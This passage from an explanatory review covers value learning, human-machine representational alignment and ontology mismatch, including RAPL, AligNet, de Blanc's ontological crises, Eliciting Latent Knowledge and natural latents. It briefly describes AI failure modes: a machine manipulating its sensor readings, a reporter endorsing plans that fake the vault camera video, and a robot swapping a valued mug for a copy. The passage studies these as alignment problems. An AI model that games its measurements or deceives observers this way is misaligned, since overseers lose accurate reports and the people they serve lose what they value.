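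As a control, Wynn and colleagues rewarded learners for choosing actions with long descriptions, and compared human similarities with similarities based on length.

| What the learner had to learn | Similarities used | Choices scoring below 50, while learning | Choices scoring below 50, new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | Human | 38 | 18 |
| Morality | Length | 594 | 438 |
| Length | Human | 72 | 476 |
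| Length | Length | 31 | 531 |

For morality, human similarities were far better in both phases. For length, they were worse during learning, so a human-like representation isn't the best for every task. But they still led to only 72 low-scoring choices on a task that has nothing to do with human values. The likely reason is that 1,000 steps allow an average of 40 tries per action, enough for a learner to memorise each score if it can tell the actions apart. The results for new actions are therefore a better test. There, human similarities helped a great deal with morality, and neither kind helped much with length. (The researchers attribute the poor result for length similarities on their own task to unlucky divisions of the actions.)

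In another test, nine chat models saw a written list of past choices and ratings and picked the next action themselves. Most models averaged less than one immoral choice per run, and the correlation between alignment and average rating was only 0.1. The models had presumably learned enough about human morality in training to find the task easy. A useful test for current chat models would need much harder cases.

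### When machines teach people

If alignment helps communication in general, it should also help when the machine is the teacher. Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* with GRADE, a task where a teacher labels one item from each category on a grid and a student labels the rest.

The teacher and student each have a grid, and an item's position on it stands for how they represent that item. To reduce alignment, the researchers shuffle the items on one grid. The teacher then picks an example from the middle of a category on its own grid, but on the student's grid that example may be at the edge, next to items from another category.

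The human experiment had 480 participants in 24 groups of 20. Some saw blank cells and others saw stick-figure dinosaurs, arranged by features such as neck length. Better alignment generally helped. An error-free teacher with an alignment of 0.3 did only about as well as one with a 40% error rate and an alignment of 0.8.

The experiment didn't test how people cope with a teacher who is sometimes wrong, though, because no participant had one. The researchers simulated the errors afterwards by changing some of the correct answers at random and marking people's responses again. If 40% of the answers change, a student keeps about 60% of her marks and gains a few by luck. So the comparison means that students of the less aligned teacher got a little over 60% as many answers right as students of the better aligned one, which is still a large difference.

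Alignment was a less reliable guide when each category filled a column of the grid. People apparently didn't expect columns, and some labelled the cells in other patterns, such as tiles. A teacher and student can therefore represent the items in the same way and still disagree about which categories are likely.

GRADE also differs from teaching values to a machine in that its learners were human and learned from labelled examples instead of demonstrations. The results support the general idea that a shared representation makes examples more informative, but they don't show how much a shared representation would help a robot that watches someone carry a mug.

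### One teacher for many students

A teacher with one student can choose examples to fit that student's representation, but a class has to share the same examples, and one that is typical of a category for one student may be at its edge for another. In simulations, Sucholutsky and colleagues gave the teacher an accurate model of every student and had it search for the examples that produced the highest average result. Accuracy was high for one student, fell quickly as the class grew, and then levelled off.

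Matching students with teachers who had similar representations helped only a little in these simulations. In one simulated school, average accuracy was 38% with matching and 37% when everyone had the most accurate teacher. In another, it was 39% either way, though matching raised accuracy among the top tenth of students from 57% to 61%.

A robot that learns from several people has a similar problem. Suppose the woman shares her desk with a colleague who groups things by owner. The letter and the coaster belong to him and the laptop to her, so he gives the letter and coaster a similarity of 1 and the other two pairs 0. If the robot averages their judgments, the letter has a similarity of 0.45 to the laptop and 0.55 to the coaster, which matches neither person's view. The robot would then guess that she rates a spill on the letter at 55, when her own similarities give 10.

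Wynn and colleagues also averaged their participants' judgments, and all the participants were English-speaking internet users in the United States. They suggest that alignment with a particular individual might work better for judgments that vary widely between people, such as difficulty.

### Training a more human-like representation

In these experiments, the researchers compared existing models or edited tables of similarities. Other researchers retrain the networks. In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this for robots that act directly on camera images. In one example, a robot trained on many people's demonstrations picks up a bag of crisps by the middle, but its user would rather it held the edge so that the crisps don't break.

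The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank examples of the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the system trains to score well by that model. Tian and colleagues found that collecting 200 rankings for a single robot task took about a day. Their method, RAPL, uses a small number of rankings to adjust how the robot represents images:

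1. The person ranks three videos of the robot from best to worst.
2. The software treats the second-best video as more similar to the best than the worst one is.
3. It adjusts a pre-trained vision network so that distances between its representations of the videos reflect this. To compare two videos, it finds the cheapest way of matching the frames of one to the frames of the other.
4. The robot's reward at each moment depends on how well its camera image matches a video of good behaviour in the new representation.

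In a simulated task where a robot arm had to push objects together, a robot trained this way succeeded about 70% of the time after 150 sets of rankings, roughly as often as one trained on the true reward. With 25 sets, it succeeded about 45% of the time. Ordinary RLHF did much worse, even with 300 sets. It appeared to learn coincidental features of the images, such as the background and the robot's own arm. A program did the ranking in these tests.

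The researchers then used a real robot arm that had learned each of three tasks from 100 demonstrations in varied styles. They trained the reward on only 20 human rankings per task, then used it to generate another 200 automatically. The table shows the share of trials in which the robot did the task the way the user preferred.

| Task and preference | Before | RLHF, 20 rankings | RLHF, 60 rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | 100 rankings labelled by hand |
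|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cup by its handle | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hold a fork by its handle and place it gently | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Hold a bag of crisps by its edge | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

These scores are more relevant to values than a simple success rate, which would count picking up a cup by the handle and picking it up with a finger in the water both as successes. RAPL did better than RLHF from the same 20 rankings in all three tasks. But each score comes from 15 trials, so a gap of 0.1 is only one or two trials.

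The method is also narrower than its name, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning, suggests. Its judgments of similarity come entirely from the user's preferences for one task, so the network learns only what matters for that task. The results show that using scarce feedback to train the representation can be more efficient than using it to train the reward directly, but not that the robot represents cups and forks as the user does.

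A broader approach trains vision models on human judgments of everyday images. The Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *When AI "thinks" like us* explains that current models have trouble connecting things that are related in meaning but look different. They also tend not to capture the levels of human categories, from "pet dog" up to "animal". Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, address these problems with a method called AligNet. They train a "teacher" model to imitate human similarity judgments, then use it to bring other vision models closer to human categories.

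The researchers compared an AligNet model with a control model that had the same starting point, and asked people to rate the similarity of the 200 pairs of images on which the two models disagreed most. People consistently gave higher ratings to the pairs that AligNet represented as more similar. This is strong evidence that the training makes a network's representation more human-like. Google DeepMind (2025), which helped develop the method, also reports that it makes vision models more robust and better at generalising. But neither finding concerns values, so researchers still need to test whether recognising that two things are related helps a model learn how someone wants them treated.

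### What similarity leaves out

A similarity score weights all pairs of actions equally, but a moral judgment may depend on just a few. Wynn and colleagues' 50 actions form 1,225 pairs, and each action appears in 49 of them. If a model's similarities matched people's exactly, except for random values in the 49 pairs involving one action, the correlation would still be about 0.96, yet the model could be completely wrong about that action. One of the 50 actions is a lifeguard saving a girl only because she was flirting with him. A model that represents this as an ordinary rescue could match people's similarities for almost all other pairs and still leave out the reason people object.

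Similarity also depends on purpose. The laptop and the letter are alike if the woman is worried about spilling coffee, but not if she needs something to prop up a lamp. A fixed table of similarities can't capture both. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports that vision models match human judgments more closely when they account for context. A robot would still have to work out which context the person has in mind.

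A robot's representation can also match the human's too closely. If the robot represented the desk exactly as the woman does when she plans, it would ignore the laptop's cable, even if its camera captured it. The robot would do better to represent the cable and still be able to recover her representation. Bobu and colleagues' formula allows this if the designer sets λ low enough, but each extra detail is another possible explanation for her detours, and she may need to give more demonstrations to rule it out.

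## Can values be conveyed when human and machine concepts do not correspond?

A woman keeps her grandmother's mug on her desk and wouldn't swap it for an identical one. A robot can measure the mug's shape, weight and temperature perfectly and still have no concept of an heirloom. An agent's *ontology* is the set of basic kinds of things in its model of the world. People's values refer to things in their own ontology, so it is unclear what a machine should learn when nothing in its ontology corresponds to them.

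### Moving a goal to a new model of the world

A machine can face the same problem when it replaces its own model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a machine that uses classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, the new model may not include atoms, which would leave the goal undefined. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. A goal defined only by the machine's sensor readings would survive the switch, but the machine's builders care about the region itself, and the machine might manipulate the readings.

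De Blanc's proposal is to translate the goal:

1. Describe each model as a set of hidden states, with the probability of each next state after each action and of each observation in each state.
2. Look for a mapping φ that turns each new state into probabilities over the old states, and for a second mapping in the other direction.
3. Test how well each model can stand in for the other. Translate a state into the other model, predict the result of an action there, translate the result back, and compare it with the first model's own prediction. Check the predicted observations too.
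4. Choose the pair of mappings with the smallest total mismatch.
5. Give each new state s the average value of the old states it maps to: U_new(s) = Σ φ(s′ | s) U_old(s′).

De Blanc's example is a machine in a corridor that it models as four cells. It can move left or right, it can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The table gives the best mapping that his program found in ten runs. The last column shows what would happen to a different, invented goal of standing in the old second cell.

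| New cell | Old cell it maps to | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the old second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The right end carries over neatly because it looks and behaves differently from every other cell. The second goal does not carry over as neatly, since the 0.5 reflects an uncertain match and nothing about the corridor determines whether the machine should aim to stand in the middle.

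De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc, and it is impractical for large models. It also has a limit that faster computers wouldn't remove, because he requires the mapping to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on what their states are called. Suppose the woman's model contains her grandmother's mug and a perfect replica, which look the same and respond identically to every action. The robot's model contains mug A and mug B. The method compares only how things behave, so matching her grandmother's mug to A scores exactly as well as matching it to B, even though she values the mug for where it came from. A record of each mug's history would break the tie, but only if both models included one.

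### What a value points to

De Blanc's method requires both models to be written out in full, and nobody can write out the woman's. Wentworth (2020) starts from this more realistic situation in *The Pointers Problem* and argues that a person's values depend mostly on *latent variables*, which she infers rather than directly observes. For example, she sees a smile and infers that someone is happy. She wants the other person to be happy, whether or not she ever finds out, so a machine that only made people look happy to her would not satisfy her values.

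But happiness is also a variable in her model, and a model can contain things that don't exist. Wentworth asks what a machine should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, but the machine can't make them happy because they don't exist.

The *pointers problem* is to find out which things in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to say what "correspond" means. A machine that plans with the person's model inherits its errors and predicts badly, but the things the person values may not be defined in the machine's own model.

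Behaviour can convey only some of a person's values. She may care about the happiness of strangers, but her choices can't show this if they never affect those strangers. She could instead rank pictures of possible worlds, but she can judge only what they show. She would rank a world low if the pictures showed mass graves, but not if they left the graves out. A machine could conclude that she wants atrocities to go unreported.

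### Two learners that fit the same examples

In the example of the graves, the machine has learned what the person would believe about a world instead of what she values in it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this confusion with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, takes a plan and forecasts what a camera in the vault will show. Another, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The designers train the reporter on cases that people can judge with confidence.

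Two different reporters could pass this training. The *direct translator* finds whatever in the predictor corresponds to the diamond's location and reports it. The *human simulator* infers what a person would believe after watching the forecast video and reports that.

| What happens | What the video shows | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
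| A clumsy thief takes the diamond | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers in the first two cases, so even a million such examples would not distinguish them. If the training data includes the third case, it favours the wrong reporter, the human simulator. Suppose nobody noticed the swap in 5 of 1,000 examples. The human simulator matches all 1,000 training answers, and the direct translator matches only 995. If the system then searches for plans that make the reporter answer "yes", a human simulator will give that answer for a plan that fakes the video as well as for one that protects the diamond.

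Demonstrations have the same weakness, because people act on what they believe. Suppose the woman carries her grandmother's mug with both hands and other mugs with one. In 2 of 100 demonstrations, a colleague has secretly swapped in the replica, and she carries it with both hands too. The rule "both hands for her grandmother's mug" fits 98 demonstrations, while "both hands for whatever she takes to be her grandmother's mug" fits all 100. With 1,000 demonstrations and the same share of swaps, the first rule would fail 20 times instead of 2. The second rule predicts her behaviour better, but a robot that took it for her values could break the mug, replace it with a good copy and count nothing as lost. Inverse construal is meant to separate beliefs from wants, but it works only if the learner's model already contains the thing she has beliefs about.

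Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and find a possible failure for each. Someone could operate the vault, try to fool the other observers and then supply the true answers. But a system that simulated the best reasoning possible with human concepts would also get these right, and would still miss tampering that relied on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but explaining a discovery may take far more computation than training a network to exploit it. People could instead adopt the most accurate model a computer can find, but nothing in that model may correspond to diamonds.

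Another remedy is to favour the simpler reporter. The simulator has to include a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. However, these definitions get longer as the predictor's ontology gets further from ours. Defining a person takes more work in terms of atoms than in terms of solid objects, and more again in terms of fields. At some point the simulator becomes simpler than the translator.

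These arguments show only that a reporter that fits the examples perfectly could still be a human simulator, not that training will produce one. The researchers reject a remedy as soon as they can describe one consistent case in which it fails, however unlikely, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would find.

### Concepts that any good model would contain

Wentworth gives trees as a hopeful example, because an alien with a very different model of the world could still notice that examining one tree tells you a good deal about the next. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) work out when one agent can be certain that another's concepts are enough to determine its own.

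Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each has a concept that fully explains the connection between the parts. Once you know the concept's value, learning about one part gives you no more information about the other, a condition called *mediation*. Bob's concept may be nothing like Alice's, but she can still be sure that his determines hers if she could work out the value of hers from either part alone, a condition called *redundancy*. A concept that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

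Temperature is the standard example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, any sizeable portion has nearly the same temperature. Apart from that, you can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one portion from those in a distant one.

The guarantee holds because Bob's concept, whatever it is, has to carry all the information that the two parts share. Anything Alice can read off either part alone is shared information, so Bob's concept must determine it. The guarantee fails without this redundancy, because Bob's concept might be a complete description of the first part or of the second, and Alice's concept has to follow from either.

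The theorem allows for small errors. In one example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, seeing the second batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. An agent who thinks only in terms of the coin's bias can determine the first majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

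The guarantee establishes that a translation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. It also requires the agents to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into parts, and many pairs of parts have no natural latent. None of the paper's worked examples is a value.

The heirloom shows why values may be harder to convey. Suppose one part of the world is the mug and the other is the grandmother's old letters about it. The letters might reveal that the mug is an heirloom, but inspecting the mug would not, so the concept fails the redundancy condition. We could instead choose the memories of two relatives, since either relative could tell you which mug is the heirloom. But if both have mistaken the colleague's replica for the heirloom, the information their memories share is the family's mistaken belief. A natural latent based on those memories would give the robot the same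 concept as a human simulator.

### Do trained models converge?

Wentworth and Lorell point to signs that minds do share many concepts. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have most of the concept. Researchers find interpretable structures in neural networks, and can sometimes merge two networks into one that works. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) goes further, arguing that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text.

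Later work has narrowed this claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger models can appear more alike by chance. Wider networks describe each item with more numbers, which raises many similarity scores even for unrelated models. Researchers also often report only the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer networks have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks are more likely to produce a high match by chance.

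The woman's desk shows why a score needs a comparison with chance. The woman compares the objects by how badly coffee would damage them, so the coaster is nearest to the letter, and the laptop and the letter are nearest to each other. The robot compares them by thickness, so the laptop and the letter are both nearest to the coaster, and the coaster is nearest to the letter. They agree on the nearest neighbour of only one object in three, the coaster. This is worse than guessing, which would match half the time on average because each object has only two possible neighbours.

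Gröger and colleagues correct for chance by repeatedly shuffling how items are paired between two models, recalculating the score each time, and counting only similarity above what shuffling typically produces. After this correction, convergence largely disappeared in measures that compare whole representations. Models still agreed about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart the neighbours are.

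You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the earlier comparison mixed up two differences, because it compared neighbours at close range but distances at long range. They therefore added a long-range measure that compares links instead of distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that connects all the items, then counted the links that two models shared. Agreement on these links also survived the correction and generally grew with model capacity. Agreement about distances weakened at both ranges as the researchers made the test stricter.

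There is decent evidence that capable models converge on which things are related. But a value learner that guesses by similarity needs more than this, because how closely they are related also matters. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structure doesn't establish that two models represent the same thing.

The evidence also reveals little about values. The closest attempt to address them may be *Representing Beauty* (2025), which uses convergence between models, and between models and the human brain, to argue for an objective element in aesthetics. But people who agree about which paintings resemble each other can still disagree about which are beautiful.

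Some evaluative concepts group things by how people regard them rather than by features the things share. For example, a gardener's weeds have little in common except that she doesn't want them. A machine could predict everything about how plants grow without the concept of a weed, and would need it only to predict what gardeners do. Models trained on human writing do have to predict people, which is a good reason to expect them to contain concepts such as fairness or cruelty in some form. However, the concept that helps them predict people's writing is what people think is fair, which can differ from what is fair when people have the facts wrong.

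### Agreeing on concepts before values

Designers could aim for shared concepts directly instead of relying on convergence. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that designers must do this before they try to align values. People disagree about values, often violently, but they can argue about them because they understand most of the world in similar terms.

One example is a child who thinks that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. If an adult pours 200 ml into a tall glass for one child and 200 ml into a short glass for another, the child with the short glass protests. She and the adult both believe in equal shares but disagree about volume. A learner without the concept of volume could watch the adult pour and conclude that he favours the child with the tall glass.

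Two agents can use the same word without sharing a concept. Rane and colleagues recall the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and the evidence fits both. Similarly, an image classifier learned to apply the label "wolf" to pictures with snow in the background.

The paper suggests starting from how people come to share concepts. According to one theory of child development, a new word starts as a placeholder that the child gradually fills with meaning. People then keep adjusting their understanding of each other through conversation, so two people with different ideas of democracy can discover the difference. Machines would also need to connect words to sight and other experience, and to adjust their understanding through conversation.

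People could also use placeholders for concepts that only the machine has. If a robot has an internal signal that reliably predicts when a grip will slip in a way people have no word for, the woman could name the signal, look at cases where it is high or low, and use the new word in her instructions.

The case for concept alignment rests on argument rather than experiment, and it may be too strict in requiring concepts to be aligned before values. People often find out what they mean by "fair" while arguing about who should get what, so concepts and values may have to develop together. Conversation also can't rule out a human simulator, a system that would use every word as people do in every case people can check.

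### What a value means and how much it weighs

Most inverse reinforcement learning produces one set of weights, so it cannot show whether two people care about a value to different degrees or mean different things by it. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that separates these differences. The method starts with a list of named values and learns a *grounding* for each, a rule that measures how well a situation satisfies that value. It also learns a *value system*, the weights a particular person places on the values. The reward is the usual weighted sum, with values in place of features.

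A hypothetical choice between two routes shows why this matters. The main road scores 0.9 for speed and the back street 0.5. If "safe" means few accidents, the main road scores 0.4 for safety and the back street 0.8. If "safe" means well lit, the main road scores 0.9 for safety and the back street 0.3.

| Driver | Weight on speed | Weight on safety | What "safe" means to her | Main road | Back street |
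|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.7 | 0.3 | Few accidents | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Beth | 0.3 | 0.7 | Few accidents | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Cara | 0.3 | 0.7 | Well lit | 0.90 | 0.36 |

Ana and Cara both take the main road. A learner that assumes everyone means "few accidents" by "safety" will infer that Cara puts more weight on speed than on safety, even though her weights are the same as Beth's. It could then send her down dark streets whenever they are quicker.

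Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues test their approach in two simulations, one of firefighting and one of choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. In the second, the values are correlated, which makes their weights harder to learn. The method makes a learner's conclusions easier to inspect, since a person can object to its idea of safety without objecting to the weight it gives safety. But someone has to supply the names of the values, and the learner can ground them only in what its model contains. Adding "heirloom" to the list would not help a robot that has no information about the mug's past.

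### The reasons behind a value

Even a separate number for each value doesn't record why a person values something. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that this omission is serious because people care about far more than they can demonstrate. You have probably never shown anyone how you feel about scorpions in your bedroom, but anyone could guess because they know you value your health.

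His proposal is to represent values as a network in which some things matter because of their effect on others. The value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is its value for its own sake and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that the person expects it to make to another outcome xᵢ. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam, and that she thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 15% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth −5 − (−15) = 10 to her, even though she gets nothing from the injection itself.

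A learner that sees a woman get vaccinated might record a reward of 10 for being vaccinated. It would then keep sending her for injections even in a year when the vaccine didn't work. A learner that recorded her reason, which was to lower her risk of illness, would value that year's vaccine at zero. It could also infer that she would value avoiding a crowded party that raised her risk from 15% to 19%, although she had never demonstrated this.

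The criticism applies to attaching a number to each outcome, but less clearly to reward functions in general. A learner could give the flu a reward of −100, leave the vaccine at zero and work out the rest by planning. De Font-Reaulx accepts that reinforcement learning already has the tools for this. The difficulty is getting the learner to assign the reward to the right outcome. The network doesn't remove the translation problem, since the things Miriam values for their own sake must still correspond to something in the learner's model. But it may reduce the number of concepts that need translating, because the learner can work out the value of things that matter only as a means.

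Reasons are also useful when a valued thing turns out not to exist. If someone wants her grandmother's ghost to be happy partly because she wants to honour her grandmother's wishes, a machine can still help her do that. A commenter on Wentworth's post argues that no general rule should settle such cases. People often have to rethink what they value when their picture of the world changes, and on this view a machine should learn which ways of rethinking they would endorse.

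A person's reasons for wanting something don't always determine what a machine should do. De Font-Reaulx asks whether a machine should help someone smoke if he wants to only because he believes that smoking is harmless. If the woman learns that her mug has always been a replica, she may stop caring about it, or she may still be fond of it after drinking from it for twenty years, so the robot would have to ask her.
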